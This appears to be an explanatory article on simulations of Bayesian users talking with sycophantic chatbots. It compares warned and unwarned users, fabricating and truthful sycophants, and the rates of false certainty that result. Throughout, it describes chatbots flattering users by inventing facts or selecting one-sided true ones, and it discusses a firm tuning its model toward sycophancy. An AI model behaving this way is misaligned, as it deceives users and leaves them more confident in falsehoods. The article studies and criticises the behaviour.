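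The ceiling also depends on her prior, which has to allow for a chatbot that agrees almost every time. Suppose a warning gave her the impression that chatbots flatter people now and then, and she treated all rates of flattery from 0 to 0.5 as equally plausible but ruled out anything higher. She would always believe that at least half the replies were honest, so each further agreement would make her more confident. She would be 99 percent sure of her view after 31 agreements in a row, compared with 12 for an unwarned user, so the mild warning would delay her false certainty but not prevent it.

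### What happens to warned users on average

Chandra and colleagues repeated their simulations with warned users and a fabricating sycophant, and plotted the users' average confidence in the truth against their average estimate of π as the conversations went on. All the paths start with both averages at 50 percent and then diverge.

On average, users learn roughly how sycophantic their chatbot is. Their estimates of π end high if it is highly sycophantic and low if it is mostly impartial.

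What warned users learn about the original question depends on the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, π. When π is low, they realise that many of the replies are informative, take them into account and grow more confident of the truth. When π is high, they realise that the chatbot is unreliable and discount its replies, so their average confidence in the truth stays near 50 percent, where it began.

At π = 1, the chatbot agrees with whatever users say, and both warned and unwarned users average about 50 percent. Unwarned users reach that average because half become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood. In this extreme case the warning works as its supporters hope, keeping every warned user between 40 and 60 percent, because the ceiling applies even to those who switch between the two views.

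At lower sycophancy rates, the averages are less informative because a group's average belief can move towards the truth while some people in it move away. Chandra and colleagues caution that the average paths hide how much individual conversations vary. Warned users suffer fewer catastrophic spirals than unwarned users at every sycophancy rate, but some warned users still have them.

### What discounting cannot restore

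Even when the warning works perfectly, a user who talks to a highly sycophantic chatbot learns almost nothing from the conversation. Discounting its agreement removes unjustified confidence but doesn't give her the evidence that an impartial chatbot would have provided.

A calculation from the model's equations shows how much she loses. In 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, she can expect 60 replies that support the truth and 40 that support the falsehood. The 20 extra replies for the truth give odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in its favour.

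If π is 0.9, only ten of the 100 replies are impartial. If she could see which ten, she would expect six to support the truth and four the falsehood. That surplus of two gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favor of the truth, or a probability of 69 percent. Most of the loss therefore happens before she discounts anything, because the other 90 replies had nothing to do with the facts.

She loses a little more because she cannot tell which replies are impartial. If she voices each view equally often, half of the ten impartial replies agree with her, and she cannot distinguish these from the 90 sycophantic ones. She can recognize the other five as impartial because they contradict her. On average, three of them contradict the falsehood and two contradict the truth, a surplus of one in favor of the truth. Together with the little she can learn from the agreements, this makes her about 60 percent confident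 of the truth. Her confidence is almost the same whether she knew π from the start or had to work it out, since by then she has a good estimate of it.

Batista and Griffiths gave participants a number puzzle that illustrates the problem of missing evidence. They attribute the poor results with the default chatbot to its omission of sequences that fitted the true rule but clashed with the participant's guess. A participant who knew that the chatbot chose examples to suit her might well have been less sure of her guess, but she still would not have seen the sequences that could have corrected it.

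Likewise, if a warned user is worried about the flu shot and a sycophantic reply mentions only the allergic reaction, she gives that report little weight, but she still has not heard about the reassuring study.

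## How often warned users still become certain of a falsehood, and why

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations with a fabricating sycophant, warned users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than unwarned users at every sycophancy rate (π). But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, warned users still had significantly more spirals than they did with an impartial chatbot. From π = 0.6 upwards, their rate of spirals fell as the chatbot became more sycophantic, while the rate for unwarned users kept rising.

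All of these rates are small. The vertical axis on the plot for warned users ends at 1.5 percent, as the marketing trade publication PPC Land points out, so at most about 150 of the 10,000 simulated conversations at each sycophancy rate contained a catastrophic spiral. Without the warning, half of users become certain of the falsehood at π = 1. At π = 0.5, the model's equations give a rate of 31 percent for unwarned users, so the warning prevented at least 19 out of every 20 spirals.

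Differences between such small rates are hard to measure. A rate of 1 percent means about 100 spirals in 10,000 conversations, and rerunning the simulation would typically change that count by about ten through chance alone. Chandra and colleagues report a significant excess over the impartial baseline only up to π = 0.5, but there may still be an excess at 0.6.

Chandra and colleagues point out that the excess appears even at π = 0.5, the warned user's average guess before the conversation starts. So the chatbot can mislead her even if she doesn't underestimate its sycophancy at the outset.

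Chandra and colleagues also paired warned users with the random fabricator, which invents claims regardless of what the user believes. It generally caused significantly fewer spirals than the sycophant, so sycophancy adds to the harm of fabrication even for warned users. This did not hold at π = 0.8 and above. They explain that frequent sycophancy is easy to notice because the replies follow the user's own statements. Frequent random invention leaves no such pattern, and the user rarely gets an honest reply to check it against.

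### What the result does and does not say

The share of warned users who become certain of the falsehood is never more than about 1.5 percent. The range "10 to 50 percent" is the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic, not of users who become certain.

The result also comes from a simulation, not a theorem, despite The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Chandra and colleagues built a formal model, ran it many times and compared the counts statistically. Their comparison holds for the settings they chose, including a user who starts undecided and facts that point to the truth three times out of five. The article's text is more careful and stresses how far the model is from real conversations.

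Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very slight increase in the rate could be dangerous at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1 percent of a billion users is still a million people. But the simulated rates do not apply to a billion real users, because they describe people who spend 100 rounds on one question and begin by giving the false answer even odds, and few conversations are like that.

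### Why some false certainty has to remain

A warned user who reasons perfectly and accurately understands how chatbots behave will still sometimes become certain of a falsehood. Certain here means 99 percent confident, and a user whose 99 percent confidence is justified should still be wrong about one time in a hundred.

The same reasoning limits how often a warned user can become certain of a falsehood. Suppose there are 198 conversations about vaccines, which are dangerous in 99 of them and safe in the other 99, and the chatbots' sycophancy rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the user assumes. If she becomes 99 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, that confidence is justified only if she is right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can be right at most 99 times, so she can be wrong in at most one of the 99 conversations where vaccines are safe. Her chance of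 a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates, is therefore at most 1/99, or about 1.01 percent.

The average cannot be zero either. If she never became certain of a falsehood, reaching 99 percent confidence would prove her right, but no single reply in the model can take her from below 99 percent to 100 percent. One reply can multiply her odds by at most 2.25, so they are still below 223 to 1 when they first pass 99 to 1. If conversations could continue forever, she would therefore become certain of the falsehood in at least about one in 223 cases, or 0.45 percent. The limit of 100 rounds lowers this figure because some users run out of time before becoming certain of anything.

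Mathematicians derive the upper limit from the theory of martingales. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) defines a martingale as a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value always equals the current one. A gambler's money over a series of fair bets is an example, because each bet can raise or lower it but the expected change is zero.

The warned user's odds on the falsehood behave like that gambler's money. Suppose that vaccines are safe and she begins by voicing the fear that they are dangerous. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates, the chatbot agrees with probability 0.7 and contradicts her with probability 0.3. Agreement multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 8/7, and contradiction multiplies them by 2/3. Her odds start at 1, so after the reply they average:

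0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves generally that the odds on a wrong hypothesis are a martingale when the right one is true. It then applies Ville's inequality (1939). If a martingale never goes below zero, its chance of ever reaching a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. The user's odds start at 1, so the chance that they ever reach 99 is at most 1/99.

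The word "ever" matters because a catastrophic spiral can happen at any point in the conversation. A user who reconsiders her belief after every reply has more chances to go wrong than one who waits until the end, but the limit already allows for this. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same point about companies that test two versions of a web page. They can check the odds after every visitor without exceeding the promised rate of false alarms.

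Actual rates are usually somewhat lower than the limit. According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024), a martingale reaches the limit exactly only if it never jumps past the threshold. For example, an unwarned user talking to an impartial chatbot correctly assumes that every reply is impartial, so the 1/99 limit applies to her. But her odds change by a factor of 1.5 at a time and jump past the threshold of 99, from 86 to 130, so her chance of false certainty is 1/130, or about 0.8 percent, if the conversation has no time limit.

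An unwarned user loses this protection when the chatbot is sycophantic, because her assumption about it is wrong. The warning restores the protection by giving her an accurate picture of the chatbots she might be talking to. This is why the rate of false certainty stays near 1 percent for warned users but climbs to 50 percent for unwarned users.

### An average over chatbots is not a promise about one chatbot

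The 1/99 limit applies to the user's average risk over every sycophancy rate she considers possible. The chatbot she talks to has only one rate, and her risk at that rate can exceed the limit if her risk at other rates is low enough. At π = 1, for example, she never becomes certain of anything, so her risk at some other rates can be above 1 percent.

In the example above, her odds on the falsehood averaged 1 after the first reply. If her chatbot's sycophancy rate is 0.8, it agrees with her false view 88 percent of the time instead of 70, and her odds average about 1.09. They rise because she weighs each agreement as if it came from a typical chatbot, when hers agrees more often. In the following rounds, she learns that its rate is high and gives its agreement less weight.

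If a label instead told her the exact rate, the 1/99 limit would apply to her own chatbot and not only to the average. With unlimited rounds, her chance of ever becoming certain of the falsehood would be between 0.67 and 1.01 percent at every rate below 1, close to the 0.8 percent for an impartial chatbot. A higher rate would mainly make her take longer to become certain of either answer. So most of the variation in risk between chatbots arises because she has to work out the rate during the conversation.

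An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that real people have a similar weakness. The experiment gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to divide an investment portfolio, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which raised 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, the chat brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat.

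When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this convergence largely disappeared, though the chat still didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users expect a normal amount of slant and correct for it, so only slant beyond that moves them. People who used AI at least once a week converged more with the ordinary chatbot, which fits this explanation because they have had more practice.

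These participants had much less chance than the simulated user to notice that their chatbot was unusual. A typical chat lasted three minutes and contained four or five messages from each side, while the warned user in the model has 100 rounds to correct her first impression. This explains why an extremely sycophantic chatbot does her so little harm. The participants' decisions were also unlike the beliefs in delusional spirals, so the experiment supports the general idea of discounting for an expected bias but provides little evidence of how often people become certain of a falsehood.

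### How contradictions make agreement credible

Agreement alone can raise a warned user's confidence to at most 60 percent. For it to rise further, the chatbot must sometimes contradict her, because this makes its agreement more credible.

The contradictions that matter are those that favour the falsehood. Suppose that vaccines are safe and she says so. The chatbot happens to reply impartially, and the fact it picks is the child's allergic reaction. This reply is true, unflattering and misleading. If *c* is the number of times this has happened, the model's equations give a ceiling on her odds:

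odds on the falsehood < 1.5^(2*c* + 1)

This calculation assumes that she treats the rate as continuous and every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. When *c* is 0, the ceiling is 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, as before. Each misleading contradiction multiplies those odds by 1.5 twice, once for the ordinary weight of an impartial fact and once for what she infers about the chatbot. If the false view were right, a long run of agreement with it could include up to 1.5 times as many impartial replies. Since only an impartial reply can contradict her, the contradiction would also be up to 1.5 times as probable.

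| Misleading contradictions so far | Highest possible confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 98.9% |
| 6 | 99.5% |

She therefore cannot have a catastrophic spiral unless the chatbot has argued for the falsehood against her stated view at least six times. It usually takes more than six, because the ceiling assumes an endless run of agreement with the false view and she has only 100 rounds.

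Two users who each receive 16 misleading replies can end up with very different beliefs. One voices the false view 16 times, and the chatbot agrees every time. She ends up 60 percent confident in that view and almost sure that the chatbot is sycophantic. The other voices the true view six times, and the chatbot contradicts her each time. By then she is 92 percent confident in the falsehood and estimates the sycophancy rate at only 12.5 percent. She then switches to the false view, the chatbot agrees with her ten times, and her confidence passes 99 percent.

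The second user is reasoning correctly. Six contradictions in a row are good evidence that a chatbot is mostly honest, and agreement from a mostly honest chatbot deserves some weight. The order of the replies doesn't matter, since she reconsiders every earlier reply when she revises her estimate of π.

A run like this is very unlikely when the truth is on the other side. In most conversations the chatbot also contradicts her when her view is false and agrees with her when it is true, and both kinds of reply move her back toward the truth, so her rate of spirals stays so low even at the sycophancy rates where spirals are most common.

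### Why moderate sycophancy is the most dangerous

A warned user thus enters a catastrophic spiral only if the chatbot contradicts the truth often enough to seem honest, and then agrees with the falsehood often enough to make her certain of it. Raising the sycophancy rate makes these contradictions rarer and the agreement more common.

The next table, calculated from the model's equations, shows both effects. It assumes that vaccines are safe and that the user voices the true view in 50 of the 100 rounds. The last column gives the sycophancy rate that would produce the same amount of agreement with her false view if vaccines were unsafe.

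| Actual π | Expected misleading contradictions | Agreement with the false view | Rate that would explain this agreement if the false view were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40% | none |
| 0.1 | 18 | 46% | none |
| 0.3 | 14 | 58% | none |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 94% | 0.85 |

An impartial chatbot agrees with a user's false view only 40 percent of the time. If the view were right, even an impartial chatbot would agree with it 60 percent of the time, and sycophancy would only raise that figure. No sycophancy rate can therefore explain such low agreement if she is right, and given enough rounds, she will notice the mismatch.

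At π = 0.3, the clue is much weaker. The chatbot agrees with the false view 58 percent of the time, while an honest chatbot would agree with a correct view 60 percent of the time. If the user voices her view 50 times, the expected difference is one agreement, 29 instead of 30, and chance alone typically changes the count by three or four.

When the chatbot is sycophantic half the time (π = 0.5), a warned user who voices only the false view cannot detect her error from its replies. It agrees with her 70 percent of the time, the same rate as a chatbot that is sycophantic 25 percent of the time would if vaccines really were dangerous. She may reasonably conclude that her chatbot flatters her and still underestimate how much.

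The user could tell the difference by voicing the true view, that vaccines are safe. The 50 percent sycophant would agree 80 percent of the time, compared with only 55 percent if vaccines were dangerous and the sycophancy rate were 25 percent. This is her most useful test, but she voices the true view less often as she becomes more confident in the falsehood.

At very high rates, a catastrophic spiral fails because the user gets too few misleading contradictions. When π is 0.9, a user who voices the truth 50 times can expect two, and her chance of getting the necessary six is only about 1.4 percent. At π = 0.5, that chance is about 95 percent. Even if she gets six, she will have heard so much agreement by then that she gives further agreement very little weight.

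Chandra and colleagues attribute the decline above π = 0.6 to users quickly noticing excessive sycophancy and becoming sceptical. The count of contradictions explains why noticing is so effective. An extremely sycophantic chatbot sends too few impartial replies to regain credibility, while a moderately sycophantic one sends enough to make its other replies believable.

### Crossing the threshold and coming back

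Chandra and colleagues count a catastrophic spiral even if the user soon recovers, so their figures measure how often warned users become certain of a falsehood at any point in the conversation. The share who are certain at the end must be the same or lower.

This way of counting leaves out an important benefit of the warning. With unlimited rounds and any sycophancy rate below 1, a warned user who becomes certain of a falsehood always returns to the truth.

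A chatbot that ever replies impartially agrees with the true view more often than with the false one. The gap is 0.2 × (1 − π), or 10 percentage points at π = 0.5 and 2 points at π = 0.9. A user who keeps voicing both views will eventually detect this gap and learn which view is true.

The user will keep voicing both the truth and the falsehood unless she becomes completely certain of one, and the theory of martingales shows that she cannot become completely certain of the falsehood. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states the theorem that a martingale which never goes below zero settles at some finite value. Her odds on the falsehood are such a martingale, so they cannot grow without end. They also cannot settle at a value such as 99 to 1, because she would still voice the truth in one round out of a hundred, and over unlimited rounds this would give her enough evidence to change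 her mind. Her odds must therefore settle at zero.

Recovery can be very slow, though. Suppose a user at π = 0.5 is 99 percent confident in the falsehood and has learned to expect the chatbot to agree with it 70 percent of the time. She learns almost nothing from further replies when she voices the false view, so her recovery depends on the one round in a hundred in which she voices the truth. By the model's equations, it takes roughly five of these to halve her odds on the falsehood, which means about 500 rounds in total, far more than the simulated conversations last.

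An unwarned user who has passed her tipping point may never recover, because she always assumes the chatbot's replies are impartial and so has no reason to discount its agreement.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user's position to one studied in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) showed that one person can influence another who reasons perfectly and knows about the attempt, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

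The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no further information the judge would acquit everyone, and with complete information she would convict 30 percent.

The prosecutor can choose how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result therefore means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60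 percent of defendants although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is never deceived. When she sees an incriminating result, she correctly believes that the chance of guilt is 50 percent. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30 percent she started with, and they do, since 60 percent of cases leave her at 50 percent and the rest leave her at zero. The prosecutor exploits the freedom to choose how the judge's beliefs are spread around that average.

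If half of all defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only if she is 99 percent sure, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and one in 99 innocent defendants. The same limit applies to the warned user's false certainty. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor could not do better by communicating in any other way, even one that let him hide evidence or lie. So even a chatbot designed to spread the falsehood could make at most one in 99 warned users certain of it, provided they knew how it was designed.

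However, the analogy is a weak description of the simulated chatbot, which has no goal like the one guiding the prosecutor's investigation. It supports whichever view the user has just voiced. A warned user becomes certain of a falsehood through an unlucky series of replies that nobody planned, and this occasionally happens with an impartial chatbot too.

Neither the chatbot nor the prosecutor knows the truth at the start, and the prosecutor begins with the same 30 percent probability of guilt as the judge. But the result of his investigation depends on whether the defendant is guilty, while a fabricating sycophant's flattery depends only on what the user has said.

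The most important difference is that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance, while the chatbot makes no such commitment and may invent its evidence. The judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the law requires him to report the result, so she knows that an innocent defendant has exactly a 3/7 chance of looking guilty. In the simulations, the chatbot does follow a fixed rule, and the user knows all of it except the sycophancy rate. Because the user doesn't know that rate, her protection holds only on average, while the judge's holds for the particular investigation she sees.

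The analogy fits better where a company stands to gain from how its chatbot answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who can check its answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to make some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If they check all answers equally often, its best policy is to exaggerate, which pushes answers away from what users believe.

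Like the prosecutor, this company acts strategically, but it cares about its reputation, not about which answer the user ends up believing. Its model's sycophancy would also vary by topic, depending on how reliable the model is in each domain. The warned user assumes a constant rate of sycophancy throughout the conversation. If she discussed several topics with such a model and applied what she learned about it on one topic to the next, she would misjudge the chatbot, and the 1/99 limit would no longer protect her.

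## Warned users facing a chatbot that says only true things

Developers could also protect users by stopping chatbots from inventing facts. Chandra and colleagues tested this remedy with a truthful sycophant, which says only true things but picks the truth that best validates the user. It caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the fabricating sycophant among unwarned users, but more among warned users.

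### How a chatbot can flatter with true facts

In the earlier example, one headline reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. The truthful sycophant tells the user about the allergic reaction if she voices doubts about the shot, and about the study if she says that vaccines are safe. Unlike the fabricating sycophant, it can't claim that the study found a link. When both headlines are reassuring, it has to contradict her fear.

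The truthful sycophant represents chatbots that cite their sources but whose developers still train them to win users' approval. Chandra and colleagues have in mind retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot searches a collection of documents and bases its reply on what it finds. The truthful sycophant is an idealised version of such a chatbot, since it never gets a fact wrong.

Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this kind of selection with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A hopeful user hears that studies have found clear benefits for weight management. A sceptical user hears that studies comparing fasting with ordinary calorie restriction find no clear advantage. Both statements can be true, because fasting could help people lose weight without working any better than calorie restriction.

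Selected truths can mislead real people too. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle experiment, the confirming chatbot was instructed to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule, yet its users found the rule far less often than participants who saw random sequences.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused this change, while their validation made people enjoy the chat more. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard chatbots did not change attitudes in this research, and that chatbots did so only sometimes, when made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable.

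### Unwarned users and the truthful sycophant

Unwarned users had fewer catastrophic spirals with the truthful sycophant than with either chatbot that invents facts. But spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate, π, rose, and the increase over the impartial baseline was already significant at π = 0.1. Chandra and colleagues had expected that truthfulness might solve the problem, since users should see a large body of true evidence over 100 rounds.

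Both results follow from the probabilities for two facts. Suppose vaccines are safe and each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting that. Both facts support it in 36 percent of rounds (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64 percent, at least one fact supports the falsehood, and a sycophantic reply can use it if the user has said vaccines are unsafe. An impartial reply supports the falsehood only 40 percent of the time.

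If she voices the true view instead, a sycophantic reply supports the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens 16 percent of the time. An undecided user is equally likely to voice either view, and the average of 64 and 16 is 40. Her first reply is therefore no more likely to mislead her than an impartial one. The danger comes from later replies, as her belief starts to influence which facts she hears. If *q* is her confidence in the falsehood:

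chance of a misleading reply = 0.4 + 0.48π(*q* − 0.5)

This chance exceeds one half only when *q* is above 0.5 + 0.21/π, which is her tipping point. The table gives values calculated from the model's equations for unwarned users, with no limit on the number of rounds. The 100-round limit in the simulations would lower some of the figures in the last column.

| π | Tipping point with the truthful sycophant | Catastrophic spirals with the fabricating sycophant | Catastrophic spirals with the truthful sycophant |
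|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 15% |

With an impartial chatbot, the figure is 0.8 percent. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* is therefore wrong, at least in these simulations, to call a sycophantic selection of true facts "just as distorting" as a false one.

The claim would be nearly right if the chatbot had more facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues gave it two for convenience. With five, it could support the falsehood 92 percent of the time, and with ten, 99.4 percent. An unwarned user would then be almost as badly off as with a chatbot that makes things up. A chatbot that can search the web can find far more than ten true reports on a topic like vaccine safety.

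### Warned users and the truthful sycophant

Chandra and colleagues then combined the two remedies. The warned user is the same as before, except that the setup implies she also knows the chatbot never invents a fact.

Warned users had fewer catastrophic spirals than unwarned users at every sycophancy rate π. But their rate of spirals rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards, whereas with the fabricating sycophant it fell at high values of π. Overall, the truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than the fabricating one did.

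This happens because a warned user gives more weight to a chatbot she knows to be truthful. It seems backwards, since a chatbot that can lie can also say everything a truthful one can. The next table, again calculated from the model's equations, shows her confidence if she keeps voicing one view and the chatbot agrees every time.

| Agreements in a row | Warned user's confidence, fabricating sycophant | Warned user's confidence, truthful sycophant |
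|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 60% | 99.7% |

When the chatbot is sycophantic but truthful, a warned user's confidence is not capped at 60 percent. It reaches 99 percent after 16 agreements in a row, compared with 12 for an unwarned user.

### Is selection harder to detect?

Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot selects facts than when it fabricates them, and the equations support this. If a user voices each view equally often, an impartial chatbot agrees with her half the time. At π = 1, a sycophantic chatbot that fabricates facts agrees every time, which is easy to notice, but a truthful one agrees only 74 percent of the time.

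A truthful sycophant's replies give the warned user weaker evidence of sycophancy, so it is harder for her to estimate π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. If the true rate is 0.5, her estimate after a hundred replies has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way with a fabricating sycophant and nearly 20 with a truthful one.

A poor estimate of π leads her to misjudge the replies. If the truthful sycophant's rate is actually 1 but her initial guess is 0.5, she at first gives each agreement a likelihood ratio of 1.38 instead of 1.31, and each contradiction 1.71 instead of 2.25. Both errors favour the view she has just voiced, and a user who is drifting towards the falsehood mostly voices it.

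Real people may not notice this kind of bias at all. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Batista and Griffiths describe a similar problem in web searches. People who type "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" don't recognise that the query is slanted, and they don't correct for it when they read the results. But nobody had warned these people, so the findings don't show how well a warned user would do.

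### Or is she right to keep listening?

The equations suggest a second explanation, unrelated to detection. A truthful chatbot's replies remain good evidence even when all of them are sycophantic.

At π = 1, the chatbot agrees with a correct view 84 percent of the time and with a mistaken one 64 percent of the time. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 84/64, or 1.31, in favor of the user's view. A contradiction is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, against her view, because the chatbot contradicts her only when neither of the two facts supports her.

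A warned user is thus right to keep listening to a truthful sycophant, and its replies keep moving her belief. Most of this movement is towards the truth, but a belief that moves further will also reach false certainty more often by chance. By contrast, a fabricating sycophant at π = 1 never makes her certain of anything, true or false. United Nations University similarly argues that warned users remain vulnerable because they cannot fully discount replies that still contain real information.

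Conlon and Schwardmann offer some evidence that people can learn from slanted advice. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those who had no chat, even though the chatbot favoured their initial leaning. However, the chatbot was not restricted to true statements, so this only partly tests the idea.

### How much each explanation accounts for

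We can separate the two explanations by imagining a label that tells the user the exact sycophancy rate, so she has nothing to detect. At π = 1, if conversations had no time limit, a truthful sycophant would still make her certain of a falsehood in roughly 0.8 to 1 percent of them, while a fabricating one never would. So the truthful sycophant would be more misleading at high rates even if users detected sycophancy perfectly, which means the second explanation must be part of the answer.

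It probably can't explain the whole result. A rate between 0.8 and 1 percent is so close to the impartial baseline that 10,000 simulated conversations would be too few to distinguish them reliably. The simulations found a significant excess, and most of it must come from the user's uncertainty about the rate, as Chandra and colleagues suspected. The danger rises above the baseline because of faint traces. It doesn't disappear at high rates, as it does with fabrication, because the replies are informative.

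The excess has a limit, because the bound of 1/99 on her average risk over all sycophancy rates applies here too.

### What fact-checking adds to a warning

The rate of catastrophic spirals measures only how often users become certain of something false. By that measure alone, fact-checking looks like a mistake once users have been warned. A chatbot that flatters a warned user with invented facts in every reply causes no catastrophic spirals, but the user learns nothing from it.

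A warned user can learn a great deal from a truthful sycophant. At every sycophancy rate π, it agrees with a true view 20 percentage points more often than with a false one. The gap is the same for an impartial chatbot, because selection raises both rates of agreement by the same amount. If she divides 100 rounds equally between the two views, she can expect ten more agreements with the true view than with the false one. Even if she doesn't know π, this difference gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. A fabricating sycophant at π = 0.9 leaves her only about 60 percent confident of the truth.

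For most purposes, the benefit to a warned user of talking to a sycophantic chatbot that says only true things outweighs the risk. She will usually find out whether vaccines are safe, and her risk of becoming certain of something false is around 1 percent.

But the benefit shrinks as the chatbot gets more facts to choose from. At π = 1, the 20-point gap falls to about 7 points with five facts and to 0.6 points with ten. With that many, the chatbot can nearly always find a true fact that supports her view, so she learns almost as little from its agreement as she would from a fabricating chatbot's. Requiring a chatbot to report the balance of the evidence would help more here than requiring each statement to be true.

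Sycophancy in real chatbots may also reduce how much evidence the user gets. The simulated chatbot reports one relevant fact in every round, however sycophantic it is. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be more sycophantic, it mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often.

The benefit also depends on the chatbot being truthful. Suppose a user knows about sycophancy but wrongly believes that fact-checking has stopped the chatbot from inventing things. She will trust its agreement as much as she should trust a truthful sycophant's. If it actually makes things up and agrees with her every time, 16 replies are enough to make her 99 percent sure of a falsehood.

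## Whether the ideal reasoner is an upper limit on how well people can do

Chandra and colleagues describe their simulated user as a theoretical upper bound on how robust people can be against sycophantic chatbots. If even an ideal Bayesian is vulnerable, they argue, we should not be surprised that people are too. This step from the simulation to real life relies on three premises:

- Given the same information, an ideal Bayesian does at least as well as a person.
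- People have no better information than the simulated user has.
- Real chatbots behave much like the simulated one.

Each premise is true of some people and some chatbots, but none is true in general.

### Ideal reasoning does not minimise false certainty

If a user's assumptions about the chatbot are right, no other way of using its replies leads to better decisions on average than Bayes' rule. But Chandra and colleagues report how often users have catastrophic spirals, and another method could make those less frequent. Someone who ignores everything chatbots tell him never has one, so he does better than the ideal reasoner on this measure, but he makes worse decisions overall because he learns nothing from chatbots.

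Forgetting can also protect people. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot's delusional message lost half its influence on the user within about 0.8 of a user turn. If an unwarned user forgot a little more slowly, so that everything she had heard lost half its weight before each new reply, an endless run of misleading replies would carry no more weight than two new ones. Her confidence in the falsehood could then never pass 69 percent. Real spirals can last for weeks, so something must keep renewing the belief.

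The simulated user is also ideal only at interpreting replies, not at choosing what to say. The probability that she voices a view equals her confidence in it, and she cannot decide to test the chatbot, as a person can. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations while undecided, with a slight leaning in each, and checking whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence.

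In Chandra and colleagues' model, a deliberate test like this would greatly speed up recovery. Suppose a warned user is 99 percent sure of the falsehood and her chatbot has a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.5. If she voices the truth in one round out of a hundred, she needs about 500 rounds to halve her odds on the falsehood. If she made herself voice it every other round, she would need about ten.

### A warned user who is wrong about the chatbot

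The model's warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and treats every sycophancy rate as possible. No real person knows this much, and someone who has read a short warning may have a firm but mistaken idea of how often chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues simulated only the extreme case of this mistake, the unwarned user, who is sure that the rate is zero, but their equations also cover the cases between these two users.

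Suppose that vaccines are safe, the true rate is 0.5, and the user is certain that it is 0.2. When she voices her fear of vaccines, she expects a chatbot to agree 52 percent of the time if the fear is mistaken. It actually agrees 70 percent of the time. Each agreement multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.31, and each contradiction multiplies them by 2/3. After one reply, her odds have on average been multiplied by:

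0.7 × 1.31 + 0.3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.12

If the user's belief about the rate were correct, the result would be exactly 1. The 1/99 limit on false certainty depends on this. Her incorrect belief tilts the result towards the falsehood, so the limit does not apply to her.

The next table shows how her risk depends on the rate she assumes, when the true rate is 0.5.

| Sycophancy rate she is sure of | Agreements in a row that make her 99% confident | Tipping point |
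|---|---|---|
| 0 (unwarned) | 12 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 22 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 27 | none |
| 0.5 (correct) | 35 | none |

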